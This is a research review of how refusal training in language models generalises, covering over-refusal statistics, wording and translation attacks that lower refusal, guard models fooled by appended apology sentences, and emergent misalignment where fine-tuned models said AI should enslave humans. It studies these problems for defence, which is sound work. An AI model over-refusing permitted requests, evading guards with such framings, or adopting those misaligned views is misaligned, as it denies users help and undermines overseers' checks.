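ThinkSafe, an earlier method that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. In the published ThinkSafe results, the model's unsafe-response rate averaged 5.6% on the same three benchmarks, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 1.2%. Training on many kinds of harm seems to have worked much better than relying on refusal to spread from one topic, though the test conditions may have differed.

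Qwen3-8B had also been through safety training before the experiment, so the political examples may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. This can take very little data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single generic example restored refusal in models that later fine-tuning had made unsafe. One example can't cover fraud, weapons and self-harm, so most of what those models needed to refuse such requests must have survived from earlier training.

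A better experiment would train a model to refuse harmful requests on one topic, such as politics, and test it on a topic left out of training, such as chemistry. Each harmful chemistry request would be paired with a harmless one about the same substance. If the model had learned a general habit of refusing, refusals would rise about equally for harmful and harmless requests, whereas if it had learned a concept of harm, they would rise mainly for the harmful ones. Some of the harmless requests should include alarming words, so that vocabulary alone can't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

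Training a control model on the same number of refusals about rivers would also help. If its unsafe-response rate on the general benchmarks fell too, that much of the drop could not come from learning about harm. The researcher should also compare the models at equal rates of over-refusal, for example by adjusting the threshold on a refusal marker like the one Jain and colleagues used.

López-Ávila and colleagues have some of the material for such a test. They used the same pipeline to build a training set about religion, with about 40,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, but have not yet built the matching test sets or used the data in an experiment.

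### Leaving out whole kinds of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to keep a kind of harm out of training, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to be helpful, and which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the HarmBench requests they used. Starting from this model largely avoids the problem of earlier safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

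The researchers used two language models to look for overlap between the training and test categories. They removed 2 of 700 harassment requests because they touched on chemical or biological harm, and found no misinformation among 700 requests about illegal acts. They also repeated the experiment with four sets of ethical principles, which guided the wording of the safe answers. The ranges below cover all four:

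| Harmful answers to requests about | Before safety training | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts | Trained on many harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 97.6% | 32–44% | 5–14% | 8–14% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 9–52% | 13–29% | 3–24% |

Two cells of the table are strict tests because the tested category was screened out of training. One tests models trained on harassment with requests about chemical and biological harm, and the other tests models trained on illegal acts with requests for misinformation. In both, the rate of harmful answers fell by more than half, so refusal spread to a kind of harm absent from the safety examples. But the models trained only on harassment still gave harmful answers to about a third or more of the chemical and biological requests, which would be far too many for a category that includes some of the most dangerous requests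 a model can receive.

Training a model to refuse requests about illegal acts worked about as well for chemical and biological harm as training it on many kinds of harm. This is weaker evidence that refusal spreads between topics than it seems, because categories with very different names can share many requests. The researchers did not screen the illegal-acts examples for chemical content, and one of the chemical and biological test requests asks where to buy party drugs, which is fairly directly a request for help breaking the law.

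HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these scores also can't show whether the models learned a concept of harm or a habit of refusing. The narrowly trained models took a clear position on most of 360 questions about ethical beliefs, so they were not refusing everything, but they might still have refused harmless questions that looked dangerous.

Classifiers show a similar pattern. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed risk topics from a classifier's training data and tested whether it would still label requests on those topics as unsafe. On three of the four topics, the classifier did about as well as with full training, but on copyright its accuracy fell to 62.2%. Del Pinal and colleagues left copyright out of their test because even their broadly trained models did badly on it. A request for the full text of a novel has no obvious victim and no violent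 or deceptive purpose, which may be why training on other harms helps so little with copyright.

Recognising that a request is harmful is easier than recognising that it belongs to a new kind of harm. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from the taxonomies given to several classifiers and tested whether they could identify unsafe content outside the remaining categories. Most struggled, so a developer can't rely on a classifier to show when its categories are out of date.

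### Why refusal reaches the wrong requests

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied the spread of refusal in networks small enough to analyse internally. Each network learned two tasks, copying the first symbol of a short string and copying the last, and had to infer from examples which one applied. Some networks trained on an even mix of the tasks throughout. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

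The researchers then trained each network to refuse one task and keep performing the other. Networks that had learned from an equal mix of the two tasks also refused many examples of the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in this training. This rarely happened in networks that had learned mostly one task first.

The difference came from how the networks had learned the tasks. When the researchers disabled one component in the equal-mix networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other, so both tasks depended on it. Disabling the same component in the other networks reduced accuracy to 2.1% on one task but left it at 99.1% on the other. Refusal training used the components that already performed the task, so refusal of one task tended to affect the other when the two shared a component.

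These networks had only two layers, and 22 of the 100 equal-mix networks learned both tasks well enough to include. Still, the result suggests why specificity is difficult. A language model probably uses much of the same machinery to answer harmful and harmless chemistry questions. There is also some evidence that different types of harm share machinery. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a mechanism common to different types, while *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds category-specific signals alongside a general one.

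In a case closer to practice, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edited a small part of a model's weights to make it refuse one category of harm, then tested it on other categories from SORRY-Bench. Refusal spread to neighbouring categories, most strongly in the larger models that already had better safety training. As with Qwen3-8B, it is hard to say how much of this spread the edit created and how much it brought out from tendencies the models already had.

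### Harmless questions close to the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues used harmless contrast examples, like those of Jain and colleagues, to limit the spread of refusal. They generated pairs of political requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one is a request for an argument that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Newspaper columnists often write such arguments, so this boundary would suit only some products.

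The researchers added 4,986 harmless requests of this kind to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 pairs kept out of training. The training data was a different mixture from the one that produced 74% over-refusal on XSTest. Refusal of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Most developers would probably accept this trade-off for requests about political persuasion, but not for requests for help with biological weapons.

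The held-out pairs came from an earlier version of the same pipeline, and the researchers had not fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training data. Still, the improvement is much larger than the differences between training runs that varied only in random seed, which reached 6.5 points on this measure.

The benefit hardly spread beyond politics. In another comparison, adding harmless political questions cut over-refusal on the held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. Similarly, over-refusal in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the pairs but rose slightly on XSTest, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer who wants a precise boundary in several topics may therefore need harmless examples in each.

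More general harmless data reduced over-refusal on XSTest, and the source of the answers seemed to matter. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside dataset with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one mixture and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. But the model also gave unsafe answers slightly more often.

They also wrote 11,955 harmless requests that look dangerous, in 18 types, and these reduced over-refusal on XSTest as well. But ten of the types are the ten that XSTest uses, so XSTest no longer measures how a model trained on these requests handles unfamiliar harmless ones.

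## Whether refusal training teaches harmfulness or surface cues

Refusal training could teach a model to recognise harm, and so to refuse whatever would help somebody do damage. It could instead teach the model to respond to surface cues, such as the alarming words and typical phrasings that harmful training requests share. Most of those requests name a crime or a weapon outright, so a model that had learned either one would refuse nearly all of them and do well on a test written in the same style.

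The two come apart when a request keeps its meaning but changes its form. Let x be a request and x′ the same request in other words or another language. If refusal depends only on harm, then B(x′) = B(x). If it depends on cues, B(x′) falls as the cues disappear, and harmless requests that happen to contain them have a high B:

| Request | Refusal, if the model learned harm | Refusal, if the model learned cues |
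|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in familiar wording | high | high |
| Harmful, in unfamiliar wording | high | low |
| Harmless, in wording typical of harmful requests | low | high |
| Harmless, in ordinary wording | low | low |

Translating harmful requests is a drastic version of the same test, because it replaces almost every word. A model that has learned to recognise harm should refuse in any language it can read, whereas one that has learned English phrases should refuse much less in other languages. Low refusal in a language the model reads badly is not good evidence for either hypothesis.

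The table leaves out a third possibility. A model's internal activity may distinguish an oddly worded harmful request from a harmless one, yet the model may still answer the harmful request. Judged only by its responses, this model looks just like one that learned surface cues. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two cases need opposite remedies. If the model makes the distinction internally but doesn't act on it, the developer has to repair the link between that distinction and refusal. If the distinction is missing, the developer needs more or better safety data.

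### New wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested harmless requests worded like harmful ones. They took a version of Llama 3 without safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet lawfully.

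Fine-tuning raised the model's refusal rate on these harmless requests from 3.6% to 71.4%, even though the helpful examples had four times the weight of the refusals. The rate fell to 45.4% as GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be less and less like the training examples. A model that had learned to judge requests only by their harmfulness would have refused hardly any of them, so similarity to the training requests must have driven many of the refusals.

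Adding more harmless data didn't necessarily reduce needless refusals. With about 22,000 general helpful examples in the training mix, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which is hard to explain even by alarming words in the problems. With only 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful ones, it refused 1%, but it also failed to refuse 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4%.

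Other evidence favours the harm hypothesis. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and vocabulary separately. A Qwen model refused 100% of harmful requests with or without alarming words, and 59% of harmless requests that contained such words. A second model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. Harm therefore mattered much more than vocabulary, although vocabulary alone was often enough to make the Qwen model refuse. These results may differ from those of Xue and colleagues because their model had no earlier safety training and learned to refuse from a narrow set of examples.

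Some of the most striking results on rewording are weaker evidence of reliance on surface cues than they seem. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) asked models natural questions related to harmful requests that the models refused. In a talk about the work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) reported that GPT-4o refused every original request but had a failure rate above 90% on the related questions, and that plain paraphrasing was much less effective at getting past refusals. The related questions therefore differed from the original requests in more than wording, and some may have asked for something milder.

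*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that the average unsafe-response rate of ten models on a standard test set rose from 3.86% to 87.54% once the requests no longer contained alarming phrases. The ten included models with good safety records, such as Gemini 3 Pro. But the rewriting could also move a request from the real world into an invented one, so the change in vocabulary can't account for all of the increase. A model might reasonably treat a question about a game differently from one about a real bank.

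Paraphrases of harmless requests avoid some of these problems, because every refusal is a mistake. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, wrote five variants of each of 2,000 harmless but risky-looking requests. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the collection. The researchers compared each refusal with the most similar requests that the same model had accepted, and scored how far the decisions conflicted. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The comparison is rough, because the score relies partly on each model's own word probabilities and the test for a paraphrase was fairly loose. Still, two models with the same over-refusal rate can evidently have very different boundaries between what they refuse and what they accept.

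Wording still matters for current models, though apparently much less than for earlier ones. Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled the most clearly harmful requests as well as its predecessor did, but was somewhat more susceptible to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. This pattern appeared in only some of their tests, and the standard instructions in Anthropic's chat app reduced it.

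### New languages

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely used ones. A model that refuses a request in Swahili is therefore probably generalising from its safety training in English.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how much refusal carries over across languages in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped 23 languages by their share of a large web crawl, counting those with more than 1% as high-resource and those with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer, as low-resource. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group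 and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

The drop varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8%, but Gemma 2 9B's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. In low-resource languages, the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests on average, so they were still much more likely to refuse harmful ones. *LSR* (2026) found a similar fall, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

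These are refusal rates, not unsafe-response rates, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) recommends measuring unsafe answers separately.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), against 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A difference that small could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages, by less than half a percentage point. But the rate was 8.8 points higher in those languages for Mistral Large 3, and 17.4 points higher for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

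On this test, the language gap has nearly closed for some of the strongest models but remains wide for many small ones. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of harmful requests in each of nine set-ups, including some that mixed languages within a request. A joint test by government AI institutes, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm.

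There is much less evidence for the rest of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Most benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. Anthropic's routine refusal tests use Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which have tens of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online.

Lee and colleagues put harmful requests about terrorism, weapons and other serious crimes to 14 models in English and Korean, and scored how dangerous the answers were from 0 to 100. Korean answers scored 10.2 points lower on average. Neither hypothesis in its simple form predicts this. If the models had learned to recognise only harm, answers in both languages should have been equally dangerous, and if they had learned to recognise English phrases, the Korean answers should have been more dangerous.

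The models may be safer in Korean because they treat the language itself as a sign of risk, or because the requests used disguises written for English, which may work less well in translation. When the researchers removed the disguises, Korean's safety advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones, so the disguises explain at least part of it. Korean answers were also about half as long, which leaves less room for dangerous detail.

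### More refusals, little progress on unfamiliar forms

The most detailed study of why refusal fails on unfamiliar forms is *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), which appeared at ICML as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They fine-tuned one copy of the base Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no safety training, on 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful instructions, and another on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful ones. GPT-4o wrote the answers in both sets, and every harmful instruction came with a short, direct refusal.

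They tested the models on plain harmful requests, which resembled the training data, and on four unfamiliar forms of harmful request (A to D). The figures are percentages of requests that received a harmful answer. The last two columns, explained below, also use the larger dataset.

| Requests | Refusals, 800 | Refusals, 5,000 | Refusals, 5,000, best of 64 tries | Reasoning, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
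| Plain | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Form A | 31.5 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Form B | 50.0 | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Form C | 66.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Form D | 84.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Average of A to D | 57.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

Training on 800 refusals was enough for fairly good results on plain requests. But with over six times as many, the model did worse on three of the four unfamiliar forms. The extra refusals may not be the cause, because the larger dataset also contained 12 times as many helpful examples, which lowered the share of refusals from 24% to 14%. Still, the result shows that adding more data of the same kind is a poor way to prepare a model for new kinds of request. A larger model didn't help either, as the 70-billion-parameter version trained on the larger dataset gave harmful answers to 69% of the unfamiliar requests on average.

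Wang and colleagues think the short refusals cause this, because a model can learn to produce a stock apology after certain patterns without using anything else it knows. Stock apologies were common in models of that generation. Of the 144 unexplained GPT-4o refusals collected in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% had identical wording. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons.

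### Best of many tries

These failures could mean that the model has not learned that the unfamiliar requests are harmful, or that it has learned this but often fails to apply it. Wang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 128 answers to each request and counting only the best one. This cut the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar forms of request by 60% on average. They conclude that the model gains enough knowledge about safety from pretraining, but that refusal training fails to make the model use it consistently.

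Picking the best of many answers makes it easy to score well by chance. If a model refuses with probability q on each try, the chance that it never refuses in N tries is (1 − q)^N. For q = 5% and N = 128, this is about 0.1%. A model that refused at random on one try in 20, regardless of harm, would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

On form D, 64% of requests received only harmful answers in eight tries. If the probability of refusal, q, were the same for every request, it would have to be about 5.4%, and fewer than 3% of requests would receive only harmful answers in 64 tries. The actual figure was 32%. The probability of refusal must therefore vary a great deal between requests, and for roughly a third of those in form D it is close to zero. The explanation that the model knows a request is harmful but doesn't always act on it may fit the other requests, but there is little sign of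 it in this third.

As a control, researchers could sample the same number of answers to harmless requests and count how often at least one is a refusal. If this happened about as often as with harmful requests, best-of-N sampling would show only that the model sometimes refuses. If it happened much less often, the model would have to be responding to some difference between the two kinds of request, such as harm or vocabulary.

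### A bound on the error

Wang and colleagues also explain the failures with a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on one kind of data and face another. In their informal version,

test error ≤ training error + d(training, test) + λ.

Here the error is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The second term, d, measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally, and λ is a constant that training can't remove. Collecting more refusals of plain requests reduces only the training error. For the 8B model that was already about 3.5%, so more refusals could lower the bound by at most that much. The error on form D was 92%, so the other two terms must add up to at least 88.5%.

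The bound doesn't determine how the 88.5% is divided between them. In the original theorem, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve on both kinds of data, given how the model represents them. If λ is small, the representation contains the necessary information but the trained model isn't using it. If λ is large, the information is missing. Best-of-N sampling also left open whether the information was missing or unused.

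Wang and colleagues argued that d is large by plotting the model's internal activity in two dimensions. Plain harmful requests clustered well away from helpful ones, while the unfamiliar forms overlapped with the helpful ones. This fits their account, but a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the model's activity, so requests that overlap in the plot may still be easy to separate. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large d allows a high error but does not guarantee one.

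### Reasoning before the refusal

Their remedy is to train the model to reason about each request before it answers. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, following guidelines to work in steps, reflect on its progress, score how safe its reasoning was and base the final answer on that score. Other models filtered out examples whose reasoning broke the guidelines or whose answer wasn't a refusal. The training data included the requests and the finished reasoning but not the guidelines, so the model had to learn to reason this way unprompted. The method is related to training on written principles, but its guidelines contain little about what is harmful.

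The average rate of harmful answers to the four unfamiliar forms of request fell from 61.4% to 16.3%. The training requests were unchanged, so the improvement came from the new answers. Some of it could be due to knowledge that GPT-4o supplied, because its written reasoning contains far more information than a short refusal. But the examples covered only plain requests, so the model still had to apply what it learned to forms that were not in its training data.

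A smaller experiment removed parts of the guidelines, and its results suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. With step-by-step reasoning alone, the rate of harmful answers on form A was 30.0%, only slightly below the 31.5% from plain refusals. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered it to 11.0%, and requiring the final answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, the model with reasoning alone wrote that a request involved illegal and harmful activities, and then fulfilled it. In another, the version with safety scores gave its own reasoning the lowest score and still answered.

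On a different Llama model, two methods that train the model's internal activity directly did better than reasoning, leaving form D at 4% and 2%, compared with 26%. The trained models did about as well as before, or better, on coding, mathematics and tool use. But those tests contain few requests that look dangerous, so they would not show whether the models had begun to refuse more harmless requests. This is a real possibility because every harmful training example ended in a refusal.

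### Signals inside the model

Looking inside a model offers a way to tell missing knowledge from unused knowledge. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h(x), its activation. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and take the difference:

v = (average for harmful) − (average for harmless).

The vector v is a direction in activation space. The product h(x)·v gives each request a score, and adding v to the activations or removing it shows whether v affects the model's behaviour.

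In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in many models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, however, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, with the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal slightly later. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that the two were only weakly similar in longer conversations.

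*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* goes further and separates the signal for each kind of harm from the general one. It computes a direction v_c for each of 11 categories and a general direction v_g from requests of all kinds, then removes from v_c the part that points along v_g:

residual = v_c − (v_c·u)u, where u is v_g scaled to length 1.

The researchers added the residual for each kind of harm to three models' activations on harmless requests. They asked the models whether each request could cause harm, and separately checked whether the models refused it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the requests. A model can therefore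 judge a request harmful without refusing it, and what leads it to refuse depends partly on the kind of harm.

The residuals that made requests seem harmful were largely the same across the three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The residuals that caused refusal varied more (0.59 to 0.80). One possible explanation is that models learn what seems harmful mainly from pretraining, which is broadly similar across developers, and learn to link it to refusal from each developer's own safety training, but the experiment didn't test this.

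Aziz and colleagues used the same kind of direction to explain the gap between languages. They computed it from ten high-resource languages and found that it still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones, including many where the models usually failed to refuse. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse.

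Information about harmfulness seems to be present in the model but unused, and a fairly small change helped. The researchers set a new threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, then strengthened or removed the signal depending on which side of the threshold a request fell. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The model still did not refuse some harmful requests, however much the researchers strengthened the signal, so a misplaced threshold is not the only problem.

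It is harder to show that such a direction represents harm rather than a style of writing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' activations to detect malicious requests, with at least 98% accuracy on familiar data. A method that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers still labelled most of these requests malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

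This problem could also affect the work on languages, because its harmful and harmless requests are not matched pairs and may differ in style as well as harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* reduces the risk by pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one. In one pair, both requests are for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but one is to grow illegal cannabis and the other heirloom tomatoes. A model could still rely on the word "cannabis" to tell them apart.

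*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examines 13 cases in which a model refused a proposition in one form but not in another with the same meaning. The model's activations also differed between the two forms. When the researchers added this difference back, refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. The form of a request can therefore change the signal that leads to refusal, even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers selected cases where this mismatch occurred, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

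### Guard models that trust the wording of a refusal

The clearest case of a learned surface cue comes from guard models, which are classifiers such as Llama Guard 3. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined the training data for two families of guards. In one dataset, WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard can do very well on such data by learning that refusal language means safety, even though an answer can contain both an apology and dangerous instructions.

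Adding a refusal sentence to a harmful answer can make a guard model change its verdict to "unharmful", even when the rest of the answer stays the same. In one test, at least one of three refusal sentences had this effect on the guard trained on WildGuardMix for 37.7% of the harmful answers. With three unrelated sentences, the figure was 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, had the same weakness, and smaller versions were generally more affected than larger ones.

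Guard models can also rate a refusal as unsafe because of its wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on different phrasings of the same refusal. The average safety score stayed above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for some requests, rephrasing the refusal changed its score by more than 0.9.

These faults matter for the experiments above because researchers often use guards to produce their data and scores. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to check that their training answers were refusals, and Wang, Qin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to count harmful answers. A guard may classify an answer as safe if the model apologises and then helps anyway, so the reported unsafe-response rates may be somewhat too low, particularly for models that have recently learned to apologise.

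Better training data seems to prevent much of the problem. A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 extra safe answers, many of which explain the danger, suggest an alternative or change the subject instead of just refusing. In two guards trained on this data or a version of it, refusal sentences changed the verdict on only about 5% of harmful answers, little more than unrelated sentences did. Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem in seven existing guards without retraining them by switching off a few internal components. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained almost as good at recognising genuine refusals.

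## What pretraining supplies where labels are missing

Many rules fit the same refusal examples, so the examples don't determine which rule a model will follow on a request unlike any of them. That depends mostly on what the model learned before refusal training. In pretraining, it learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, which gave it strong tendencies to reply the way people reply to one another.

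### The pretrained prior, knowledge and personas

Let the pretrained prior, p₀(y | x), be the probability distribution that a model assigns to responses *y* after request *x* at the end of pretraining. Summing p₀ over all refusals gives B₀(x), the refusal rate from which safety training starts. Earlier chatbots also influence this rate, because web text now includes many conversations in which they refuse requests.

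A pretrained model's prior is different from its knowledge, meaning what it can say about ethics. It may be able to explain why a fake bank email is fraud and still write the email if the preceding text looks like a thread on a scammers' forum.

It is also different from a persona, which is one character the model can simulate. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write stiffly at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, as long as the values stay the same. If *c* stands for a character who might be writing, the prior is a weighted sum over all of them:

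p₀(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

A pretrained model's prediction combines the replies that different kinds of writers might give. If the request is for a fake bank email, a scammer would write it, a fraud officer would refuse, and a novelist would ask where it fits in the story. The scammer and the fraud officer may know equally well how such emails work, so more knowledge of harm doesn't by itself make a model refuse.

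### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose the harmful examples in a training set all concern fraud, weapons or self-harm, and the harmless examples all concern other things. Two rules fit this set:

- R₁: refuse harmful requests;
- R₂: refuse all requests on the three listed topics.

Let D be the labelled data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule given the data is P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D). Dividing the expression for R₁ by the one for R₂ removes P(D):

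P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

The left side is the posterior odds. The first bracket compares how well the rules predict the labels, and the second is the prior odds. Here both rules predict every label equally well, so the first bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, whether there are 100 examples or 100,000.

A learner that weighed the rules this way would refuse a harmful request about cruelty to animals with probability 0.8 if the prior odds were 4 to 1 in favour of R₁, and with probability 0.2 if they were 1 to 4. Learners with either prior would get the same score on a test that covered only fraud, weapons and self-harm.

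An example shifts the odds between R₁ and R₂ only if the two rules predict different labels for it. For instance, a question about how banks spot fake emails would be answered under R₁ and refused under R₂. Suppose each rule gives probability 0.95 to the label it predicts. One such question, labelled as harmless, multiplies the odds in favour of R₁ by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and two multiply them by 361. Two examples would therefore turn prior odds of 100 to 1 against R₁ into 3.6 to 1 in its favour. This may be why even a few contrast examples helped the model that Jain and colleagues trained.

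But contrast examples on the listed topics can't distinguish R₁ from a third rule, which is to refuse *harmful* requests on those topics and answer everything else. Which of the two the model learns again depends on the prior, until the developer adds a harmful example from outside the list.

### Where neural networks depart from the calculation

Neural networks follow Bayes' rule only loosely. Under the rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Minder and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same material, including short moral comments on some of the documents. The comments were spread throughout pretraining for the first model and came only at the end for the second. After identical fine-tuning, the first model chose the risky option in a set of moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the second.

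Training a model on material that has no bearing on whether it should refuse harmful requests can still weaken its refusals. When the same researchers trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The new training had overwritten some of the old behaviour, and mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples kept the rate at about 2%.

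Networks also tend to reuse components they already have, as Bruijns and colleagues' small networks did, so refusal can spread further than the examples imply. The odds calculation is therefore a good guide to when labels leave a question open, but not to exactly how a given model will answer it.

### The assistant as a selected character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same reasoning to characters instead of rules. The three work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

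*The persona selection model* describes each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. Training on request *x* and response *y* raises the weight of characters who would say *y* to *x* and lowers the weight of those who wouldn't. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the conversation can shift which one appears. One predicts what the model will do with an unfamiliar request by asking what the assistant character would do.

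On this account, refusing the bank email is evidence of an honest character, but also of a merely timid or officious one, and the wording of the refusal can help to tell them apart. Marks and colleagues expect that if an assistant with confidential developer instructions learns to claim ignorance of them, it will become more willing to lie in general. They would instead train it to say openly that it can't share the instructions.

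The model accounts best for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans or that an unhappy wife might hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

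Two of their control experiments suggest that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a security class. On the persona account, someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least contemptuous of the user, whereas someone who supplies them on request is only being helpful. The same pattern appears in a more benign case, where a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states.

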